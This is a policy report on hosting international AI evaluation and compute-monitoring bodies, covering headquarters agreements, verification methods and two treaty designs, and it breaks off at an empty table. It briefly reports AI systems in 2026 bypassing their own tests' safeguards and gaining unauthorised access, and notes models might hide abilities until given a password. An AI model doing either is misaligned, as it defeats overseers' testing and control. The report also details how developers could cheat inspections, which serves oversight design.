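# Who should host and run international AI evaluation and compute oversight: neutral states, international bodies or great powers

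## What would be administered, and what a host can do

Several governments want an international institution that could test the most capable artificial intelligence models and check what happens inside the largest computing sites. States or organisations would have to provide its premises, staff, machines, money and rules. Some proposals would place the institution in a neutral country, some would put it under the United Nations, and some would leave it to the United States and China, whose companies build most of these models.

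Very few places produce frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or the chips they run on. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that American developers built every model that has topped its capabilities index since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on that index, a level that an OpenAI model had passed in March. Of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Oversight became pressing in 2026 because capable systems bypassed the safeguards of their own tests and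 gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. That September, 22 leaders cited such incidents in a joint statement asking UN members to explore a new institution, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the signatories that Hindustan Times listed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

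### Three jobs

People who discuss "an AI agency" tend to treat testing models, monitoring compute, and judging and announcing the results as one job. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies, including one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and colleagues for a single authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance and restrict deployment. But these tasks have different requirements, so a country well placed for one may be useless for another.

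Testing, or evaluation, means structured trials of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Access is scarce. Anyone can pay to send questions to a released model, but only to the public version, with its safeguards on. Testing a model before release or with its safeguards off requires the developer's cooperation. Studying or retraining it freely requires its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers have been giving outsiders less to work with. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 80 were released without their training code. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) warns that the international safety research project it sketches might struggle to get adequate access to the strongest models from every relevant developer.

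Where a test runs also affects its security and the equipment the evaluator needs. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the evaluator needs few chips, but the developer may be able to see the questions and train its next model on them. If the model moves to the evaluator's machines, the questions are safer, but the weights are less safe and the evaluator needs a data centre. Either way, the evaluator needs people who can design the tests, including specialists in fields such as computer security or biology, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

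Monitoring compute requires much less access to the models than evaluation does. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and also the calculation they perform, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). A monitor checks where large stocks of chips are and what their owners use them for. It needs sales and customs records, cooperation from cloud companies, some technical means of measurement, and above all permission to enter sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large clusters are easier to find than data or algorithms because they are big physical objects. But world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and at that pace a year-old chip count would cover less than a third of current capacity.

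Finding the chips does not show how they are used. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A monitor working from declared stocks would miss all of these chips. Even a perfect count of chips in China would leave out the computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US export rules generally permit and Epoch AI excludes from its smuggling estimate. Secrecy also makes monitoring harder, because a site's location and capacity can reveal something of military value.

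Judging results and announcing them needs less equipment than the other functions but more consent. Somebody has to decide whether a test result means a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or whether an unexplained stretch of computing amounts to a breach. That takes the findings of the testers and monitors, thresholds that the parties agreed beforehand, a voting rule, and the right to publish. The evidence will often be arguable. The UN board regards present techniques for examining a model's inner workings as inadequate for proving anything about them to another party, so the decision will depend heavily on who interprets the tests. Publishing the full evidence may reveal a trade secret or a dangerous method, but if only the verdict is published, other governments have to take it on trust. The September Call envisages an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a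 capability threshold, but its signatories left the thresholds for later negotiation.

The three need not stay together. Ho's 2023 scheme assigned standards and compliance monitoring to one organisation, access to advanced models for safety research to another, and the building of scientific consensus to a separate commission. A testing centre that holds model weights needs guarded buildings and a great deal of electricity, whereas a judging panel could meet in any conference room.

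### Five roles behind one word

"Hosting" an AI agency may mean that the agency is located in a country, that the country's people run it, or that the country's government is in charge of it. These are separate roles, and there are others that the word doesn't convey at all. For example, forty states might set up a testing centre in Uruguay.

| Role | What the party does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
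| Host state | Provides the territory, admits the staff, protects the premises | Uruguay |
| Operator | Employs the people who test or monitor | A South Korean research institute |
| Governing board | Sets the rules and budget, appoints the director, adopts findings | Twelve states that the members elect |
| Supplier | Provides chips, models and technical knowledge | The United States, through its companies and export licences |
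| Enforcer | Makes a violation costly | The European Union, which bars failing models from its market |

Suppose the Korean staff find that a new American model can hack into power stations, and the board adopts the finding. The US government is annoyed and stops licensing replacement chips, so the centre works more slowly each month with the chips it has. The European Union is in the middle of a trade negotiation and decides to leave the model on sale. Uruguay has acted properly and remained neutral throughout, but the finding has changed nothing and the next one will take longer.

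Something close to the supplier's part in this has already happened. In 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, suspended two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026). An evaluator in any country that relied on ordinary access to those models could not have tested them during those weeks, whatever its host had promised.

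One party can hold several roles. A great power that hosts, operates and supplies a body can influence it without controlling its board.

### What a headquarters agreement grants

International bodies have no territory of their own, so each depends on the law of the state where it sits. A headquarters agreement is a treaty that reduces this dependence. The terms vary, but the core is fairly standard. Local police may not enter the premises without the director's consent. Local courts may not try the body or order the seizure of its property, and its archives are off limits. Staff, and usually the delegates of member states, have a right to enter the country. The body pays no direct taxes. The host promises to protect the building and to help keep water, electricity and communications running, and the two sides commonly agree to arbitrate disputes.

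All of this depends on a promise by the host, which controls the police. If the host breaks that promise, the body can protest, go to arbitration and wait for a ruling. A host also has considerable discretion without breaking the agreement. Many agreements give it some say over the entry of people it considers a security risk, and even where they do not, a consulate can take two months to issue a visa to an inspector who had to arrive within a week. Some agreements also allow the host to end them after a period of notice.

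A host can use electricity as leverage over an AI facility in a way it cannot over a secretariat, because officials can work on laptops through a power cut but AI chips stop running. The facility could lose power even if nobody intends to harm it, since someone has to decide which large customers to disconnect in a shortage. The chips themselves are also exposed. The agreement forbids seizing them on the premises, but they have to pass through customs first, and a new government or an emergency can weaken the agreement's protection.

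Spying is probably the most serious of these risks for a body that holds model weights. An intelligence service can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place, so the body may never find out, whereas a stolen container of nuclear material would be missed at the next inventory. The host controls the telephone lines, knows the contractors and may own the building next door. The UN board mentions one partial remedy, neutral data centres that the parties build jointly and guard themselves. The host would then not control the locks or the guards, though the power line would still cross its territory. The board also lists confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two sides run a test while each keeps its own inputs hidden, but doubts that it would hold against every state's capabilities.

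A host may also obstruct the body it hosts on another government's behalf. That government can threaten the host's exports, security guarantee or supply of AI chips, and the host can then comply by means that look routine, such as delaying visas or letting a lease lapse. A small state with one dominant trading partner is vulnerable to this pressure even if its legal system is excellent, and a headquarters agreement does not bind the government applying the pressure.

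For compute monitoring, the agreement covers only a fraction of the problem. The headquarters may be in one country, but the inspectors have to work wherever the chips are. Every state with a large data centre therefore becomes a host during an inspection, and each visit needs its own right of entry. On present figures, most of the computing power to inspect is in the United States.

### Neutral states, small states, great powers, international bodies

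A neutral state stays outside the rival alliances, by law or by policy. Austria is a borderline case. Its constitution has committed it to neutrality since 1955 and it belongs to no military alliance, but it applies European Union sanctions as a member state, and a government under those sanctions has some reason to doubt Austria's neutrality. Neutrality also depends on the dispute, since a state can be outside every military alliance and still buy all its advanced chips from one side.

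A small state is not necessarily neutral, though people often use the words as if one implied the other. A small state is one whose population and economy give it little power to set terms alone, and there is no agreed cut-off. Norway and Finland, which launched the September Call, are both small, but they are members of NATO, so neither is neutral in a dispute that involves the United States. The Netherlands is a borderline case of a small state because it has about 18 million people but is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

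For the purposes of AI, a great power is a state that can develop frontier models or cut off others' supply of AI chips, and can also withstand the consequences of leaving an agreement. For older cases, the term means the leading military powers of the time. The United States easily meets the AI definition. China has models close behind the frontier and an economy large enough to withstand leaving an agreement. Britain's status is doubtful. Google DeepMind, one of the three developers whose models set the records on Epoch's index between 2023 and June 2026, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Britain would also probably suffer heavily if it left an AI agreement over Washington's objection.

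*International AI Institutions* includes under "international body" formal organisations with a founding treaty, such as the World Health Organization; small secretariats that serve a single treaty; and informal groups of states, such as the G7. The G7 is the borderline case because it has no founding treaty, permanent staff or headquarters. It can issue standards, but it could not hold model weights or sign a headquarters agreement until its members created a more formal organisation.

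### Four questions for every case

Labels of this kind give little indication of who would prevail in a dispute, and the answers to four questions are a better guide. The questions apply equally to a nuclear fuel store, an inspection team on a ceasefire line and an AI testing centre.

1. Who controls the site? This covers the land, the guards, the power supply and the decision to let someone through the door.
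2. Who controls supplies and knowledge? A body that cannot replace its chips, or cannot test a model without the developer's engineers, depends on whoever can.
3. Who pays and appoints? A state that provides a large share of the budget can withhold it, and a state with a veto over the director has influence before the work starts.
4. Who can refuse or leave at low cost? The cost to the party that leaves is one half of the answer, and the damage to the body is the other.

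A country's refusal to cooperate can affect the country and the oversight body very differently. If Uruguay withdrew from the hypothetical centre, it would lose prestige and some jobs, and the centre would have a difficult year while it moved. If the United States refused entry to compute inspectors, it would avoid an intrusion it may never have wanted, but the inspectors would be unable to monitor most of the world's AI chips.

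## What an inspector of AI computing must see and hold

An inspector in a data centre sees rows of near-identical cabinets and cannot tell by looking whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The files that would show which, above all the model's weights, are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

Two long reports from July 2025 look for a way around this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on anyone who uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not yet been peer reviewed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, centres its scheme on a data centre that rival states build and guard together.

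Under both schemes, the owner of the chips first declares what it has and what it did with them, and the inspector then checks the declaration. An owner can cheat in four ways: it can describe a training run falsely, describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices the breach, do secret work on declared chips, or hide whole sites. A cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest check.

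| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of the work they ran | The inspector may not trust the chip maker, and many flaws are permanent |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices copy a sample of the traffic between chips | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while separate chips re-run samples of the work | Wide margins of error |
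| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately to the inspector | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States use agents, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think any one layer, if fully built, could cover all four kinds of cheating, so using several would provide backup if one failed. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, while the other three need a great deal.

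### Counting the chips

To count the chips, the inspector needs a list of sites, the chips' serial numbers, the manufacturers' sales records and a right of entry. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that counting could start at once. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips bought before the scheme began are harder to account for, because somebody has to reconstruct where they have been.

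The count exposes where a country keeps its computing power and how much it has. Baker and colleagues consider that tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Armed forces may still refuse to reveal where their AI chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest that they could use sealed data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container once, and its owner could then move it anywhere, as long as its sensors kept reporting that nobody had opened it. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, partly because the sensor readings might reveal the container's location.

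All this happens on site, usually in the developer's country or a country where it rents computing capacity. Only the register of results could be kept in a third country.

### Establishing what the chips did

A record of use is far more sensitive than a chip count because it includes the model's weights, training data, code and intermediate results, which are most of what a rival would want to steal. Harack and colleagues would therefore leave the record with the developer and give the inspector only a cryptographic commitment to it. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it lets the inspector confirm that a file the developer produces later has not changed. The strings could be stored in any country, but the AI chips or network hardware at the developer's site must generate them.

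A commitment stops the developer from rewriting its declaration. It does not prove that the declaration is complete, so the inspector also has to add up the chip time. One method in the RAND paper divides the declared operations by what a chip could do in an hour:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, and a developer can cheat by understating it. At 40% utilisation, a declared run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would occupy about 161,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the developer secretly reached 50%, it would need only about 129,000. That would leave about 32,000 chips free for the whole period, enough for a hidden run a quarter as large as the declared one.

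Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume every developer is efficient, which closes most of this gap. But then an honest operator with inefficient software cannot account for all its chip time and looks guilty. They suggest giving such operators technical help, so the inspector's side would be improving the performance of the people it inspects.

Power meters and other sensors can narrow the uncertainty, but they must be attached to the developer's machines. A small margin of error might require one device for every chip, or millions in all. Developers will also suspect that a foreign meter is a spying device. The remedies in the RAND paper are having both sides vet the design, dismantling a random sample of the devices, keeping all of them off the internet, and having inspectors read the logs on site under supervision. Network taps are more intrusive because they read the traffic.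 They are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the developer shares the key.

### Re-running a sample

The inspector can now check whether the declared work produced the declared model. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so under these schemes the inspector repeats only a part that the developer could not predict.

Suppose a developer logs a training run in 10,000 segments. Each segment starts and ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The inspector loads a segment's first checkpoint, repeats the calculation with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Suppose also that 1% of the segments are false and that a re-run always exposes a false one.

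A single random choice misses the false segments with probability 0.99. The probability that 300 choices all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Three hundred segments are 3% of the run, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip of the H100 class, Nvidia's leading model of 2023, that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the inspector would need about 4,800 of them to finish the check in that time. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, the chips alone would cost about $145 million. This one check would use more computing than the 10²⁵ FLOP of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

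The 95% chance of detection also depends on how much of the log is false. With only ten false segments, the same 300 re-runs have about a 26% chance of catching one, and getting back to 95% would take about 2,600 re-runs, more than a quarter of the original computation. A developer could splice together records of two different runs so that only the join is false, and 300 random re-runs would then have a 3% chance of finding it. To catch splices, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment, in addition to fully re-running a few.

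The check depends on the developer not knowing the sample in advance. If the developer knows which 300 segments the inspector will choose, it can put the 100 false ones among the other 9,700, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to zero. All 300 re-run segments then pass, and the inspector's report looks the same as a report on an honest run. If the developer learns the sample half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 48%.

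A host can defeat the check without knowing in advance which segments the inspector will draw. Suppose the records stay at the developer's site and a power failure there makes 100 segments unreadable. If those were the false ones, and the inspector draws a replacement for any that come up, the check is again worthless, even though 99% of the log is open to inspection. The agreement would have to treat a missing segment as a failed one, at least beyond some small allowance, and honest developers would have to pay for very reliable storage.

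Commitments help here if the developer commits to the complete log before the parties draw the sample. To keep either side from steering the draw, each can commit to a secret number before both reveal them, and the sum then determines which segments they sample. Neither can predict the sum while the other's number is secret. If a party refuses to reveal its number after seeing the other's, the agreement has to count that as a breach too, since otherwise the party could back out of any draw it disliked.

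A false segment may also pass a re-run. A developer could submit code that appears to train the model but only loads results hidden in the data, and the inspector's machines would reproduce them. Baker and colleagues list several defences, such as setting the starting values and the order of the data at random, rather than letting the developer choose them. They acknowledge that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. A random order also does not work when the model generates its own data during training.

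The sampled segments could be re-run in a third country, but their checkpoints, data and code would have to go there, which would worry a developer more than almost any other export.

### Testing the finished model

The inspector next has to find out what the model can do. This requires the weights, or at least a way to run them, and a set of tests, so the inspected party has to keep the weights secret and the inspector has to keep the tests secret.

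Confidential computing, the chip feature that keeps each side's inputs hidden, is meant for this situation. The parties read the testing program beforehand, the chip runs it on encrypted weights and secret questions, and only a short result comes out. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such technology in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. Some evidence supports the UN board's doubts about whether the feature could resist a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 alone across its own and AMD's versions of the feature and related security features.

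A fixed program that reports only pass or fail best protects the developer's confidential information, but it cannot follow up on a strange answer. Human testers can, although each intermediate result they see may reveal some of that information. Baker and colleagues also mention AI testers whose memory could be wiped afterwards, if such systems become reliable enough.

The inspector also has to confirm that it is testing the right model. A developer might submit a safe version and deploy another, so the weights under test must match the commitments from training and from the machines that serve customers. Even if they match, the model might hide an ability until it receives a password, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem. Testing is still the step that a third country could host most easily. The weights have to travel, but the test questions can stay secret from the developer's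 government, and nobody needs to visit the original machines.

### A facility that both sides trust

Re-running and testing both require a place where the developer is willing to send its secrets and which produces results the inspector will believe. The RAND paper's version is a "trusted cluster", which the two sides control jointly. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the chips, and so can rely on the results. The developer guards the space around the chips, searches people as they leave and restricts what goes out by cable or radio. The cluster could be on the developer's site or elsewhere.

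Harack and colleagues propose a jointly guarded data centre in which neither party could see the other's data. They also propose a workshop where the parties would inspect each device together, because if they took turns, whoever had it last could tamper with it.

These designs reduce what the host must be trusted with, but the choice of country still matters. Harack and colleagues note that a state leaving an agreement may be able to seize whatever is on its territory. If the centre is in the United States or China, one of the two main rivals gains that option. If it is in a third country, that country gains it instead.

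In the example above, checking one very large run every 90 days would take about 4,800 chips, so checking ten in the same period would take 48,000. This would still be a small data centre by the standards of the leading developers, and a middle-sized country could supply the building and the electricity.

It could not supply the chips. A re-run may give slightly different results on a different type of chip, and even on the same type, so the centre would probably need the same kinds of chips as the developers. To check American and Chinese runs, it might have to buy from both Nvidia and Huawei. A developer could instead convert its code to run on the centre's hardware, but somebody would then have to check the conversion. Imitating one chip in software on another is hardly practical, because an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 10,000 times.

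Building this centre would be hard even if the chips were available. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among what still has to be built. Harack and colleagues ask for research on a realistic plan for a neutral centre.

### Looking for what nobody declared

To find hidden sites, inspectors need information that the inspected state has not volunteered. Satellite pictures, electricity data and construction records can suggest where to look, but an owner can hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking factory. Scher and Thiergart would rather trace chips from their few manufacturers than search for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of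 up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far below the frontier, but Harack and colleagues assume the method will work for large models and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres too.

People may be the inspector's best source of information. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and both lists omit most of the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers send relevant employees one at a time to a building that the inspector guards near their offices. If everybody goes regularly, a visit does not identify the whistleblower. The plan would require the inspector to be in the developer's country and the developer's government to leave the employees alone afterwards. A violator could also share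 the secret with only a few trusted people, and automation may reduce the number who need to know.

Analysts could study the evidence in any country, but most of the secret intelligence would come from great powers. Baker and colleagues expect that a third-party inspector would seem less likely than a rival government to steal secrets, but would lack the major states' intelligence services. The inspector could ask those states to share what they find, but it would then have to decide whether to believe an accusation from a government with an interest in the result, and it might never see the source.

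### What exists now

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. Physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records and export controls are available today. Trustworthy operation counters inside chips, proof that a particular run produced a particular model, and secure remote shutdown need further research. A system that blocks a training run until several governments approve it cryptographically is still speculative. The methods that would be most useful for a treaty are mostly the least developed. These ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret programmes may be further along.

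He estimates that the most important new chip features will take six to eight years or more, because engineers have to develop them and the new chips then have to replace old ones. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Much of the difference arises because they would rely on security features that some chips already have, or on new devices in the network, which they think engineers might build and deploy in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for network taps that capture all traffic, since Baker and colleagues note that some of the relevant connections are proprietary or packaged together with the AI chips, though simpler taps that capture less would be ready sooner.

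Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector without a reliable meter can count in person. An agency that started soon would therefore depend heavily on visits, cameras and interviews in the developer's country, and a neutral headquarters would do little to secure these. The work that could most easily move abroad, such as re-running samples, needs facilities that nobody has built.

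### The supplier inside the chip

Whoever makes the chips can undermine the inspection from anywhere. Attacking finished chips one at a time is slow even for a state with an advanced laboratory, but a flaw inserted during design or manufacture reaches every chip in the production run. Buyers cannot rule out such a flaw by examining the chips. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and the techniques that might come close would destroy it.

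This problem affects both sides of an inspection. A Chinese developer may fear that an American chip sends information to Washington. An inspector may fear that a chip maker is helping its government to cheat, for example by making the chip sign false records. If the neutral centre uses the same chips, both suspicions apply there too, however well the site is guarded.

Location checks are an inspection tool that can quickly come to look like a weapon. In the usual design, a server sends a chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can therefore be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make it seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, so several servers in different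 places can narrow down the area. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. The denial could not settle the matter, because a buyer has no practical way to prove that a chip has no hidden functions.

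The American proposals added to the suspicion. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, export controls still included no way to verify where a chip had gone after its sale. He judged that software checks needed engineering but no fundamental research, and that versions able to withstand serious tampering needed more of both.

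A location check only shows where a chip is. Ansari also describes proposals for "region locking", which would disable a chip that could not prove its location. The government that controlled the lock could shut down another country's data centres, and perhaps the neutral testing centre. An international agency could run the servers and require several governments to approve any shutdown. But the keys that would identify today's Nvidia chips are installed during manufacture, so the agency would still have to trust the supplier.

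## Two designs: a treaty led by the United States and China, and an agency for all states

The governments that control the supply of AI chips can weaken an inspection even if they have no formal part in it, so anyone designing an agency has to decide how much power to give them. Of two detailed proposals, one puts the United States and China jointly in charge, while the other gives inspection to a wider group of states but leaves the development of the strongest models to the United States and its allies.

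The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published the first design in November 2025 as a full draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition of this kind. The 2026 conference version of the paper presents the treaty as a way to carry out such a prohibition.

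The second proposal would let AI development continue under inspection. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes four institutions that could develop from existing national rules and export controls over years or decades.

### What the treaty would ban

The treaty bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance, and smaller runs need none. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, because 50 to 100 models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025 and nobody can recall published weights. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

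The treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above this size. That looks too short, since the drafters' own appendix on locating chips allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100.

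Better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing alone ineffective. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last.

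### Who decides and who inspects

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts and funds the budget, and appoints and can dismiss the head of a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body sets verification methods, receives declarations and tests models. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

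Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, partly for access to chips and partly under pressure. These states would accept the same limits but have much less influence. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the Council's members agreed on it. The Council could admit more members later, and the drafters leave that to negotiation.

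Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. It gives the technical body its code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the site, and training can start only if both approve in writing. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and at the end.

To check for hidden sites, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to open the site. Both the host state and the state that made the request must accept the inspectors, and no state has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

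The United States and China would also run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it received, unfiltered. This conflicts with another article, which bars members from accessing a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. If the Brazilian university handed over a copy of its model, the technical body would apparently have to share it with Washington and Beijing, even without the consent that the other article requires.

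If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, any member can use force. The treaty mentions sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Members should try sanctions and other milder measures first if there is time, but they do not need the Council's permission to use force. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would probably not be an ordinary member because of its disputed status. The drafters suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

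### Leaving the treaty

A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During those months it must disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under Council-approved control. After it leaves, other members can still use force if they have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

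That would make leaving very damaging for a small state. If the United States left, the penalty would depend on American cooperation, because the government would have to dismantle a large part of the world's AI computing power under the supervision required by a treaty it had just rejected. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

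The draft mentions stronger guarantees without adopting them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. Chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. States could also move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Both powers would have to trust the host country to act against either of them. The draft doesn't name a host country or a location for the technical body's headquarters.

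### What the drafters concede

The treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Scher and colleagues also accept that verification could leak sensitive information. To reduce that risk, they would log and supervise access to data, and allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites such as military data centres. They acknowledge that exceptions for sensitive sites could weaken the treaty if other members thought them unfair.

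Scher and colleagues concede that a government could also abuse the system for authoritarian purposes. AI computing would be concentrated in known places, and the government could see who trains what and where AI researchers work. The United States and China would interview researchers and could station auditors in organisations they considered high-risk. Scher and colleagues still think a world without a treaty is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence. This comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly near, since anyone who doubts that would see new surveillance powers and little in return.

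The drafters believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but could become inadequate as AI advances. They say neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest six stages, starting with a joint declaration and exchanges of information and reaching the full treaty only at the fourth.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield begins with national regulation. Companies would notify their governments of very large training runs, assess the risks beforehand and submit the models for independent tests. The usual threshold when he wrote was 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training.

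His second institution is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would develop common standards, check compliance and help its members share in the benefits of AI. Its powers would grow slowly, and at first it would only compare what companies had promised with what they published and what independent testers found. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and finally it would visit data centres. Inspectors might then examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features.

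A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some enforcement power, because members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The agreement needs few participants because the supply chain is concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country denied new chips would fall behind fairly quickly, since chips become outdated within a few years.

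Belfield relied on assessments that smuggling was relatively small. That is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of China's computing power was smuggled. Smuggling on that scale makes exclusion much less of a threat, though it does not make an export ban useless.

The fourth institution, a partnership between the US government, allied governments and large companies, would develop frontier models itself. Belfield's main reason for it is cost. If the trends he describes continue, the data centre for a leading model in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could share that cost and contribute chips, researchers and electricity.

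Here Belfield gives most of the control to the United States. The clusters would be on American soil, American security agencies would protect them, and the US government would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners. He considers letting all participants vote but expects this would lead to gridlock or to decisions against the United States. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and to which allies contribute money and parts. China would be excluded because of the risk of espionage.

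Belfield ranks this partnership above a private or a purely national project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other criteria. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. If it succeeded, chip makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. He says this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. The agency could oversee the partnership and the transfer of its models to licensed users in other countries.

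In principle, all states could share in standards, monitoring and benefits while the United States controlled the most powerful models. But Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, because of the general US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of Chinese spying. The agency would therefore probably start with one alliance, which would leave it unable to inspect Chinese data centres, although Chinese models are close behind the frontier.

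### The four questions

| Question | Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|
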